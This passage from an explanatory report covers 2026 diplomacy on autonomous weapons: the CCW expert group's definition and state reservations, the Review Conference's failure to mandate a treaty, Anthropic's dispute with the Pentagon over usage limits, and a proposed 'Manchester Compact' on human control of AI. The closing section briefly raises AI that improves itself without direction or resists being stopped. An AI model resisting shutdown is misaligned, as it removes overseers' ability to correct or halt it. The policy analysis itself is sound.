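The report also describes which weapons it covers. Aurel Sari's post on EJIL: Talk! quotes the definition, which covers a combination of weapons and other components "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" without intervention by the person operating it. The definition is broad because it depends on capability. Sari argues that a sensor somewhere in a military network might count as part of an autonomous weapon because it could feed data to one. The hypothetical ship could fire without approval, so its air-defence system might be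 covered even when the captain keeps it in approval mode.

Shortly before the adoption, in den Bosch read out the group's understanding of one exception, for attacks on a "specific group of targets". According to a United Nations transcript, the exception applies when the people carrying out an attack have themselves identified the group of targets, such as a particular formation, but not when they specify a class of targets and the weapon selects from it. The definition would therefore exclude missiles that divide a line of tanks someone has seen among themselves, but include a missile that searches a set area for any tank. Amoroso and Tamburrini made a similar distinction.

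At the same sitting, Turkey said that it would join the consensus on certain understandings. One was that "control and human judgment" does not require "constant direct human control" at every phase of a weapon's use. Another was that a weapon may perform autonomous functions within mission parameters that a person has authorised beforehand.

Norway and Pakistan wanted stronger wording, but they had also accepted Turkey's first point, that control need not be constant or direct, so that point weakened the requirement less than it may seem to. Turkey's other reservations weakened it more. Turkey said the phrase created no legal standard beyond the existing laws of war, and that the word "must" in the report bound each state only as far as its existing obligations did. If other states read the report the same way, it commits them to nothing new. Turkey also opposed using the group's work as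 the basis for a treaty.

Austria complained at the preparatory meeting that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch also thought the report did not reflect all the progress states had made, but considered it a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

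The report combines the three views. Its prohibition on weapons whose effects people can't anticipate and limit comes from the first view, its provisions on training and automation bias come from the second, and its acceptance of indirect control lets states follow the third. It leaves open whether control must continue after launch, the main point on which those states disagreed.

### Two more years of talks

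By then, support for a treaty had grown. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 states that were ready to negotiate from the rolling text, and a year later more than 70 backed it, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The convention's Review Conference met in November 2026 to decide what to do with the report.

The conference ended on Saturday 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Jurist reports that opposition from the United States, Russia and other military powers blocked the mandate. The conference instead gave the expert group 2027 and 2028 to draft an international instrument. States will then decide whether it becomes a binding protocol or a voluntary framework.

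The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons and raised procedural objections. At the preparatory meeting in September, its delegate called human control an important element of obeying the law, but wanted each state to choose the "specific forms and methods". Governments could easily sign such a rule, since each would also decide whether it was complying.

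Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states that wanted a binding protocol. They and their supporters argued that governments had not written the laws of war with automated targeting in mind. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

The Swiss president of the conference called the outcome a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted that states had not agreed to negotiate a treaty at once. The Swiss description is fair insofar as the group must now draft an instrument and not just its elements, but the same states can still block a binding instrument in 2028.

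Supporters could pursue a treaty outside the convention, as supporters of a landmine ban did in 1997. The UN General Assembly decides by majority, and in December 2024 it voted 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, to hold consultations on autonomous weapons in New York. Russia, which voted against, says discussing them outside the convention would be counterproductive. A treaty made without the main military powers would not bind them, though the landmine ban has influenced some countries that never joined it.

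### A limit written into a contract

While diplomats argued over a treaty, Anthropic, as a supplier, sought assurances that the US military would not use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in February 2026 that the best current models were not reliable enough to run such weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose and refused the restrictions. It then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that keeps a company out of defence work.

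The Pentagon's argument has some merit. Elected governments, rather than private companies, are accountable for how armed forces fight. The department also argued that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a danger. If the company that supplied the ship's software could alter it remotely, the captain could not be sure it would work in battle.

Anthropic could reply that a supplier is free to decline work it considers unsafe and probably knows its product's faults better than the buyer does. A contractual limit also doesn't need a remote switch, because the navy could promise not to use fully automatic mode and a court could deal with a breach afterwards. However, the supplier might never hear of a breach on a classified network.

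In August a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, but on 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. The majority accepted that the company's influence over its models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On 13 October the company asked for a rehearing, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The ruling still stood in mid-November.

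These cases concern the government's power over a supplier, so they do not settle how much control people must keep over a weapon. Anthropic's condition resembles the first view because it would exclude a machine from one kind of decision, but Amodei's reason for it would disappear if the models became reliable enough. The condition did not cover software that recommends targets, such as Maven, which reportedly ran Claude during the war with Iran. A contract binds only the company that signs it, so the Pentagon can buy a model from a competitor that does not ask for that promise.

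### The Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office published the appeal as *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Britain will chair the G20 group of large economies in 2027 and wants the group to adopt a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use.

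Burnham's main worry was AI that improves itself without human direction, so the proposal covers much more than weapons. It is most relevant to whether a system will resist being stopped, which the weapons texts address only by requiring deactivation. Disclosure and independent checks would also give outsiders some evidence that humans actually have control. That fits the second view, but there is no agreed text yet, and "always" could mean anything from approving every action to being able to switch a system off.

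Britain would have to explain how the promise fits its defence policy, under which setting a weapon's limits beforehand can be enough. It would also need the agreement of the United States and Russia, both G20 members, which had blocked a mandate for binding rules on weapons nine days earlier. Both would find a voluntary compact easier to accept. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Burnham wants international principles to come before a British AI bill, so for now the proposal places no duty on companies in Britain either.
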